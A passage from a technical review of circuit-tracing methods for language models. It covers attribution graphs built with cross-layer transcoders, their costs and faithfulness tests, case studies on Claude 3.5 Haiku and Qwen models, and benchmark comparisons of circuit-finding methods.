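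|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Feature B | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| A token | – | – | 0.3 |
| An error term | – | – | 0.2 |

The edges add up to 1.1, which is above the threshold, so the target's activation is 1.1. If feature A were half as active, its edge would shrink to 0.6 and the total to 0.5, which would switch the target off. This prediction is exact in the local replacement model because the researchers made the function linear before taking its slope, whereas the slopes in attribution patching give only estimates.

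The 1.2 is calculated in the local replacement model, not measured in the original model. If a researcher halved feature A's contribution in the original model, heads might attend to different positions, the scaling factors would change, and the real MLPs might respond differently from the transcoder. An edge weight therefore describes the local replacement model with no estimation error, but it can have any amount of substitution error as a description of the original.

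Freezing attention also leaves some of the model's behaviour unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but does not explain why the model attends to that word, which is the interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods could explain this behaviour. The name circuit in GPT-2 small would raise the same problem, because its S-inhibition heads turn the name movers' attention away from the subject, and an attribution graph has no edges for effects on attention.

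### Pruning by indirect influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating how much each node influences the output along all paths:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide each node's incoming edges by their total so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
2. Add up the paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
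3. Read each node's influence on the output tokens from B, weighting the tokens by their probability.
4. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence. Then keep the strongest of their edges until those account for 98% of what remains.

If the output gets 70% of its input from feature X, and X gets 60% of its input from feature Z, then Z's influence on the output through X is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Z would score zero in a ranking based only on direct edges to the output.

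Because this calculation uses absolute values, it gives a large share of the influence to inputs that cancel out, such as +5 and −5 to the same feature. Pruning therefore keeps both, and the reader has to notice that their combined effect is zero.

Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues report results at four pruning thresholds for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG". Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that people can inspect, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

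| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ameisen and colleagues set the threshold by hand, at a level that kept the important paths and left a graph small enough to read.

### How the 18-layer model completes an acronym

The main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". The model's vocabulary has a special token for capital letters, so "DAG" is a single token and one graph can explain it.

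The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These in turn activate features that promote the whole of "DAG". Other features activate on tokens inside an acronym, or on an N at the start of one, and raise the logit of "DAG" directly.

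The researchers grouped related features by hand into what they call supernodes. Three separate features are active on the word "Digital", each responding to it in different contexts or with different capitalization. The researchers combined these into one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. The "say D_" supernode contains six features, and "say _A" contains only one.

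"National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by affecting where the model attends, which the graph cannot show. They checked the main paths by intervening on the original model. For example, suppressing the "Digital" or "Analytics" features weakened the later "say DA_" features, as expected from the graph.

### Tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the 30-million-feature transcoder to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model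 answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also asked the model for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

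Ameisen and colleagues traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. Some paths compute the approximate size of the answer and another computes its last digit, which together give 95. The last-digit path includes features that act like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9.

Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because the method worked on them. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a rough figure based on their own judgement. They say that even in the successful cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Attention accounts for some of the failures, and error terms for others. When a request to write malware used scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused. A graph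 also leaves out inactive features by default, although a feature can matter because something has switched it off. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. In a joint report by researchers from five organisations, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen compare graphs to execution traces, which record one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. According to the report, other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers as a helix, while graphs of addition show only separate lookup features. Researchers usually find such general patterns by comparing many prompts.

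### What a graph costs

Ameisen and colleagues estimated the cost of training cross-layer transcoders for two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google. The table combines these estimates with the cost of computing and reading a graph:

| Step | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train for a model with 2 billion parameters | 2 million features, 1 billion tokens | about 210 H100-hours |
| Train for a model with 9 billion parameters | 5 million features, 3 billion tokens | about 3,844 H100-hours |
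| Compute a graph for 18L | 20 tokens, 88 features each | about 1,760 backward passes |
| Compute a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku | 20 tokens, 235 features each | about 4,700 backward passes |
| Read a graph | one prompt | 1 to 2 hours of a researcher's time |

Training the transcoder takes by far the most compute, but it happens only once per model. The figure for the 9-billion-parameter model is about 3.4 times that for a single Edge Pruning run on CodeLlama-13B. That run produced a circuit for one task in one prompt format, whereas a transcoder can be used on any prompt.

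Computing the graph takes far more passes than attribution patching, where one backward pass covers every component, because every active feature is also a target that needs its own backward pass. A 20-token prompt takes 1,760 backward passes, equivalent to about 3,520 forward passes if each backward pass counts as two. Removing each of the 1,760 features in turn would take half as much compute and would measure real effects in the original model. But those would be total effects, which do not show which features are directly connected.

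The number of backward passes grows in proportion to prompt length. At 88 features per token, a 1,000-token prompt would need 88,000 passes, and each would take longer than on a shorter prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes start from the output and compute the incoming edges of the most influential features first, stopping when the graph is large enough. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) stops at the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. Stopping early saves compute but can add search error, since the algorithm never traces the inputs of a feature it has ranked too low.

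A researcher then has to interpret the graph. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can see the key mechanisms in under ten minutes, and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though checking it takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the total at a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words. These times are for graphs that worked, so the average time per success is longer when failed graphs are included. If a researcher spent two hours on every graph and a quarter of them gave useful insight, each success would take eight hours on average.

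### Open tools and cheaper training

Researchers outside Anthropic can now avoid much of this work. The joint report describes Circuit Tracer, an open library that computes graphs for several small models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, using transcoders that others have already trained. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released another library, Attribute. The website Neuronpedia computes graphs on its own machines, and its users had made more than 7,000 by the time of the report.

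The first version of Circuit Tracer used per-layer transcoders, which need less memory because researchers can train each layer separately. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder for every later layer, so the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers. In tests on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the computation, even with the same number of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic. The report also recommends training a transcoder with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph will keep, then pruning the rest.

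Storage can be as much of an obstacle as computation. Saving the activations of every layer of a one-billion-parameter Llama model for one billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a training library that compresses the saved activations, reducing them from about 20 terabytes to about 4 in a 300-million-token run on Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the computation in a cross-layer transcoder goes into the decoders, although only a few features are active for each token. The library reduces this computation by looking up only the decoders it needs once activations are sparse enough.

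The run took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, or 136 GPU-hours, and produced a transcoder with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. Its encoders and decoders have about 20 billion weights in total, many times more than the model it describes. Scaling Ameisen and colleagues' estimate down to this size and number of tokens gives roughly 20 GPU-hours. Their estimate assumes the GPUs run at half their maximum speed, which a real run may not achieve, so the figures for the larger models are probably optimistic for an academic group.

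### Automatic labels

A transcoder with a million features has too many for people to label by hand. Draye and colleagues' library runs about 10 million tokens of text through the transcoder and collects the passages that activate each feature most strongly. It can also use a language model to describe what those passages have in common. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the next step by clustering the nodes of a finished graph into labelled supernodes.

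Both tools speed up a first reading, but it is unclear how reliable the labels are. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels and generally found human ones more reliable. They also tried several ways of grouping features automatically, and none produced all the groupings they needed.

Human labels can be wrong too. When the researchers looked only at example passages, they thought the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was a feature for answers that end in 5, because of the text that followed the points where it was active. They could determine exactly what such features respond to by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Most subjects have no complete set of inputs to run, and a language model that labels features from example passages has the same incomplete evidence the researchers had.

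### Beyond text

Researchers have also applied transcoders to other kinds of model. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses them to trace circuits in models of single-cell biology. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts them to FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. It uses separate transcoders for the image and the text, and each receives the current step as an extra input. At three depths in the model, the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs about as accurately as sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features, or slightly better. Using transcoders to trace connections through an MLP therefore did not reduce reconstruction accuracy in this model.

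*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes both images and text, and uses the transcoders to compute attribution graphs. Software finds the features, computes the edges and removes the weak ones, but human experts still work out the final circuit from each graph.

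## Testing whether attribution graphs describe the original model

Every edge weight in an attribution graph is exact for the local replacement model, which by construction matches the original model's output on the one prompt it was built for. Whether the graph also describes the original model depends on mechanistic faithfulness, or how similarly the two models respond to interventions. Ameisen and colleagues ran several tests of this and found that the match gets worse as effects pass through more layers.

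### Matching the output

The simplest test is whether the full replacement model, without error terms, chooses the same next token as the original. With the largest transcoder for 18L, the two models matched on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easiest cases. The test is also demanding because they trained the transcoder on activations from the original model, while in the replacement model each layer receives the accumulated errors of earlier layers.

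Other prompts and transcoders can give a very different figure. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement on its own task prompts for the smallest Qwen-3 model, and concludes that poor transcoders cannot explain why a circuit was missing from that model's graphs. This conclusion is too strong, because the replacement model could produce the same output as the original in a different way.

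*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a comparison that reveals more about mechanism. A researcher can replace one MLP at a time, replace them all but give each replacement clean inputs from the original model, or replace them all and let errors carry forward. If every replacement copied its MLP's computation exactly, all three tests would give similar results.

### Comparing interventions

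Working in the original model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. They compared these changes with the influence of one feature on another in the graph, summed over all paths. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. However, the comparison used absolute values, so it would not detect cases where the graph showed one feature exciting another that it actually suppressed.

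A broader test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Even if the prediction is scaled to minimise the error, a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so most of the error at this layer probably came from the direction of the change rather than its size.

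The discrepancies compounded over later layers, where the direction became gradually less accurate and the size could be badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size is wrong because the local replacement model holds the normalisation factors fixed, while the original model recomputes them. The largest transcoders also did slightly worse on direction, although they reconstruct activations better. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results.

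The researchers froze the attention patterns in both models for this test. In normal use, a perturbation can also change where the original model attends, which would add to the discrepancy.

### Why a direct edge nearly always passes

Most of the evidence for individual graphs comes from steering experiments, in which researchers strengthen or suppress a group of features and check whether later features change as expected. Simply adding a cross-layer feature's output at every layer could count its effect twice, because its effect on one layer may already cause part of its effect on the next. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

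1. Choose a range of layers and a new activation for the feature.
2. Compute what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature's contribution changed.
3. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at those values, keep attention frozen, and run the original model from the end of the range.

Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C raises the logit of a token. If A contributes 1.2 to the input of B, reversing the sign of A's activation should lower that input by 2.4. The experiment will nearly always confirm this, and is guaranteed to if the intervention range extends to B's layer, because it repeats the calculation that produced the edge weight. A's decoder vector passes through the residual stream and the frozen heads to B's encoder vector, without any response from the original model's MLPs along the way.

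The effects on C and the output are more informative because the change in B has to pass through the original model's MLPs. If those MLPs don't respond to B as the transcoder does, C will not change as expected. A steering experiment is therefore evidence for a graph only where it tests a path of two or more steps.

Even these tests are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues usually steered whole supernodes, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the output changed. In the acronym example, reversing "say _A" only slightly affected "DAG", and they had to steer five times as strongly to see a clear effect.

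When the model was adding 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91. The graph correctly separated the last digit from the approximate size of the sum, but it didn't predict the exact answers.

### Replacement and completeness scores

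Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than unexplained error. Both use the positive edge shares from the pruning calculation. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. The completeness score gives partial credit for nodes whose input comes partly from error nodes. It is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

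For example, suppose the output gets 75% of its input from one feature and 25% from an error node. The feature gets 60% of its input from a token and 40% from another error node.

- Replacement score: 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45.
- Completeness score: (1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.60) / (1 + 0.75) = 0.69.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two 18L graphs for the same prompt. The replacement score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with per-layer ones, but the completeness scores were close (0.80 and 0.78). Shorter paths may explain part of the gap in replacement scores, because they lose influence to error nodes at fewer steps. If every step loses 20%, 64% of the influence survives two steps but only 41% survives four. In another pair of example graphs, the average path was 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Across a larger set of prompts, switching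 from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change of method.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, raised both scores by changing how a cross-layer transcoder chooses its active features. The usual method gives each feature a threshold and penalises activity during training. Cross-Layer TopK instead ranks the features of all layers together for each token and keeps a fixed number, so layers that are hard to reconstruct can have more. Zhuo and colleagues trained four versions on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and scored their graphs on 100 prompts:

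| Method | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Thresholds with a penalty (JumpReLU) | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Shared budget across a batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |

The threshold method has the second-highest scores despite the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths that avoid error nodes. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a more accurate transcoder. Neither score tests mechanistic faithfulness, because both are calculated from the graph alone, without intervening on the original model.

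### What the graphs leave out

Because attention is frozen, the graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally". In a harder case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and to features for tokens that follow it. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because information about which option is right affects the output by directing attention.

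Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. A researcher can add them by hand, but a transcoder has millions, so it is hard to choose which ones to add. Ameisen and colleagues found Haiku's features for being unable to answer by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking for features active in at least one of each pair. This method requires a hypothesis about what to compare, though, and one of the main benefits of the graphs is that researchers can explore a model without one.

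Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the largest 18L transcoder and 21.7% for the largest Haiku one. Features can also be narrower than their labels suggest. Haiku completed twelve test prompts with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve, so a feature labelled "say 'during'" covers only some of the cases where the model outputs that word.

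### Adding attention to the graphs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain attention. A head decides how strongly to attend from one position to another by computing a score from the residual stream at both positions. If each residual stream is a sum of feature vectors, plus a constant and an error, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

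attention score = sum over i and j of (query-side part i)ᵀ · W_QK · (key-side part j)

W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers look at the largest terms. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributes to each edge to identify the heads that need explaining.

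On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention. This suggests that other heads normally compensate, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

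In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to positions with "correct answer" features. Kamath and colleagues supported this explanation by suppressing those features on option B and adding them to option A or C.

With this extension, the number of possible paths through attention heads between two distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But edges through MLPs are then no longer linear, and that linearity was the main reason for using transcoders. The method also explains attention scores before the softmax makes positions compete for attention, so researchers must still check by hand why a head did not attend elsewhere.

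Other researchers also replace the attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which replaces attention heads with sparse, more interpretable units. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can now generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that contain both Lorsa units and transcoder features. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the same combination on a chess model. Its replacement layers all explained more than 60% of the variance in the outputs they replaced, but Lorsa performed less well in the middle layers. Replacing attention makes it visible in the graph but adds another source of substitution error.

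### How sparsity can favour the wrong mechanism

A transcoder's training rewards accurate outputs and few active features. Neither requires it to compute the outputs in the way the original model does. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example from Anthropic in which a transcoder learns something that the original doesn't contain. The original is a single layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

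|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs correctly learns these two features for each input. Olah then repeated one data point in the training data, with its first three inputs equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The faithful solution uses three active features for this point, but the transcoder learned a sparser solution, with one extra feature that detected the whole point and produced all three outputs.

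The difference appears when the input changes. A simplified version of the extra feature has activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes it to all three outputs. On (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.5, the original model gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the extra feature gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A graph built on the extra feature would wrongly show all three outputs depending on the first input.

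This error occurs within one layer. Cross-layer transcoders can also turn several steps into one, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows in another toy model. Its researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand to compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer works out whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d. The second layer combines the two results. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The resulting graph has paths from the inputs to the intermediate results and separate paths from the inputs to the answer, but nothing connects the intermediate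 results to the answer. Per-layer transcoders kept the two steps.

The sparsity loss encourages this because it depends on the combined length of all a feature's decoder vectors. Two features with activation 1 that each write a vector of length 1 add 2 × tanh(1) = 1.52 to the loss, taking the constant c as 1. One feature with the same activation that writes both vectors has a combined length of √2 and adds tanh(1.41) = 0.89. Once an early feature is active, writing to later layers adds little to the loss.

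The same incentive seems to affect transcoders trained on real models. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder, the last layer averaged 0.9 active features per token, compared with 13.8 in layer 3.

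Graphs built from the two kinds of transcoder can also give different explanations of the same behaviour. When Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, it follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead. The features had a similar effect in an invented licence. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features and suggests that the model looks up a memorised text. The suppression result favours the per-layer explanation, but the true circuit is unknown, so some of the intermediate steps in the per-layer graph may not exist in the model.

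If cross-layer transcoders do skip steps that the original model performs, their higher replacement scores are partly misleading, since some of their paths are short only because those steps are missing.

### Replies and remedies

Olah points out that transcoders have limited room to diverge from the original model's computation, because they have to match its activations after every layer. This argument is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, because an early feature can match a late layer's output without using anything computed in between.

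Some readers of the Boolean example objected that a single layer can compute the function, so a one-step description might be good enough. Others argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The researchers replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solves the task, and that two different algorithms can give the same answer on every input. Interventions can still distinguish them, because blocking the intermediate results stops the original network from ever giving a positive answer but would not change the replacement's answer, which comes directly from the first-layer features.

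As a remedy, Olah proposes matching the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that shows how each output responds to each input. An extra term in the training loss penalises differences between the transcoder's slopes and the original layer's, comparing them along random directions to avoid computing the whole matrix. In the absolute-value example, this removed the memorised feature but left the others slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doesn't recommend a perfect match in real models, where superposition probably adds slopes that no feature should reproduce.

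For cross-layer transcoders, the simplest remedy is to penalise each decoder vector separately, so that writing to two layers incurs about the same penalty as using two features. The researchers who gave the Boolean example had not tested this, and an informal trial on Qwen 3 showed little difference in how active features were spread across layers. They also suggest limiting how far a feature can write. In an 80-layer model, letting each feature write to only five layers would cut the layer pairs that need decoders from 3,240 to 390. This would reduce the compute needed for training and rule out the longest shortcuts, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

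### Greater-Than as a known answer

Researchers can also check a graph against an already known mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. In the mechanism that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found by hand, individual MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier years, in a pattern that shifts with the starting year.

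Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. The replacement model built from it chose the same token as the original model 59% of the time. Goodfire computed an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely tokens and measured how each feature affected every possible ending for about 100 starting years.

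Many of the features were relevant. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" was most active before larger years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals. But it promoted large endings almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 1790. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 1711. One feature promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, and another promoted even numbers after odd ones.

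The transcoder therefore identified the right kind of information without the original study's manual experiments, but it didn't identify the same components. The feature for 1711 resembles the memorised feature in Olah's toy model. However, Goodfire selected all the features from a single prompt, which favours features specific to that prompt, and measured each feature's direct effect on the output in isolation. The mismatch is therefore a reason to suspect, but not proof, that the transcoder computes the task differently from GPT-2 small.

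### From a graph to a causal claim

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* shows how researchers can treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it. Hanna and Ameisen asked whether Qwen-3 models plan a word before they write it. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" correctly.

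In the graphs, features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". They activated features for saying "a" or "an", which raised the logit of "an". This is a path of two steps, so an intervention can test it. Hanna and Ameisen tested the planning features on many examples:

- **Removing them.** Where a model had answered correctly, setting the features to zero made "an" less likely. It had almost no effect on examples where the answer was "a".
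- **Boosting them.** Where a model had failed, multiplying their activations by five greatly improved its performance on "an" examples, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.
- **Boosting random features.** This did not help, so the improvement did not come from just any disturbance. Removing random features did occasionally harm performance.
- **Blocking the indirect path.** With all other features frozen, removing the planning features did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped.

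The last test matters most for the graph because freezing the other features would have made little difference if the "accountant" features raised the logit of "an" directly. The results suggest that, on sentences like these, the features for the planned noun affect the choice of article largely through other features. They don't show that the graph lists every feature involved or that its edge weights are accurate.

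The same approach can also show the limits of a claim. For rhyming couplets, the graphs showed features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these features and added features for a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for the ordinary rhyme when there was no steering, so these features help determine the final word.

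Planning should also change the words that lead up to the rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word of each second line and asked the steered model to complete it. The model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line as after the line it had written while steered. The models therefore kept track of the rhyme but mostly did not adjust the earlier words to fit it, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku in the "rabbit" example.

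## Comparing circuit-finding methods on the same tasks

Patching every edge exactly can take thousands of times as many passes as estimating the effects with gradients, so it is worthwhile only if it finds better circuits. Most papers compare a few methods on their own sets of tasks, so their results are hard to combine. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues tests every method on the same tasks and prompts and scores all the circuits the same way.

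### Four tasks and two areas

MIB includes the name task, arithmetic with numbers up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The first two tasks were already heavily studied, and Mueller and colleagues chose the others because they were not. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). MIB uses 11 combinations of these models and tasks, leaving out those where the model does the task badly. It also includes a fifth, very small model whose makers trained it to implement a known circuit for the name task.

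Each method scores every edge. The benchmark uses the scores to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, gives all other edges their corrupted values and plots faithfulness against circuit size. It then measures two areas:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best.

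A circuit that outperforms the full model gets a better CPR but a worse CMD. For example, if faithfulness were 2 at every circuit size, CPR would be 2 and CMD would be 1.

Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. If a method ranks the edges at random and faithfulness stays at 0 up to half the edges, then rises steadily to 1, the area under the curve is a triangle of 0.25 and the area above it is 0.75. Random rankings get these scores on the name task in GPT-2 small. Circuits with at most 1% of the edges, the ones a person might be able to read, take up only 1% of the horizontal axis, so a method can do well on MIB without finding good small circuits.

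### Where exact patching wins

Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, so exact edge patching has scores for only three combinations and the model with the known circuit. Each pair of numbers in the table gives CPR, then CMD. The last column shows how well each method ranked the known circuit's edges above the others, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Known circuit |
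|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.97 / 0.03 | 0.98 / 0.03 | 1.17 / 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 | 0.44 |

Exact patching did best in GPT-2 small but fell well behind EAP-IG in Qwen. One possible reason is that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer prompts because it was so slow. They also suggest that it may have done worse because it scores each edge in isolation. Its score of 0.28 on the known circuit is harder to explain, because too few prompts would normally push the score towards 0.5, not below the random ranking's score.

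Uniform gradient sampling produces the learned mask by training a probability for each edge. Like Edge Pruning, which MIB did not test, it accounts for how edges interact. Because it trains the circuit to match the full model's output, it does better on CMD than on CPR. It needed too much memory to run on Gemma or Llama, even on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

EAP-IG had the best average on both measures. Its CPR was higher than EAP's on all 11 combinations, so the extra gradient steps were worth the added computation. Using still more computation did not reliably help. The slower layer-by-layer version ranked the known circuit's edges best, with a score of 0.81, but had a lower CPR than ordinary EAP-IG on nine of the 11 combinations.

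### Combining methods

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for an open competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) covers eight circuit-finding methods from three teams.

One team's best entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. On the private test prompts for the name task, it reached a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen. On the same kind of test, Mueller and colleagues report 2.39 and 1.20 for exact patching, and 1.89 and 1.73 for EAP-IG.

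Another team kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how it used them to choose edges. An edge's score can be positive on one sample of prompts and negative on another, so the team resampled the prompts and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. This method had a CMD of 0.08 or less on eight of the nine combinations the team entered. On the ninth, multiple choice in Llama, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

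The remaining team scored whole paths from input to output. The method's CPR on the name task was 2.24 in GPT-2 small but 0.35 in Qwen, barely above random.

Arad and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the measure. They did not compare running times, so the competition results don't show whether the gains justify the extra compute. The averaged entry requires running Edge Pruning as well as three gradient methods. GIM, which changes only the backward pass, had a higher CPR than the averaged entry on the names and multiple-choice tasks in Qwen, though the two may have been tested on different prompts.

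### The test also shapes the score

MIB always replaces the values of edges outside a circuit with values from a corrupted prompt. This favours methods that use the same replacement in their search. On the name task in GPT-2 small, EAP had a CPR of 1.20 when it estimated the effect of replacing values with corrupted ones, and 0.29 when it estimated the effect of replacing them with averages.

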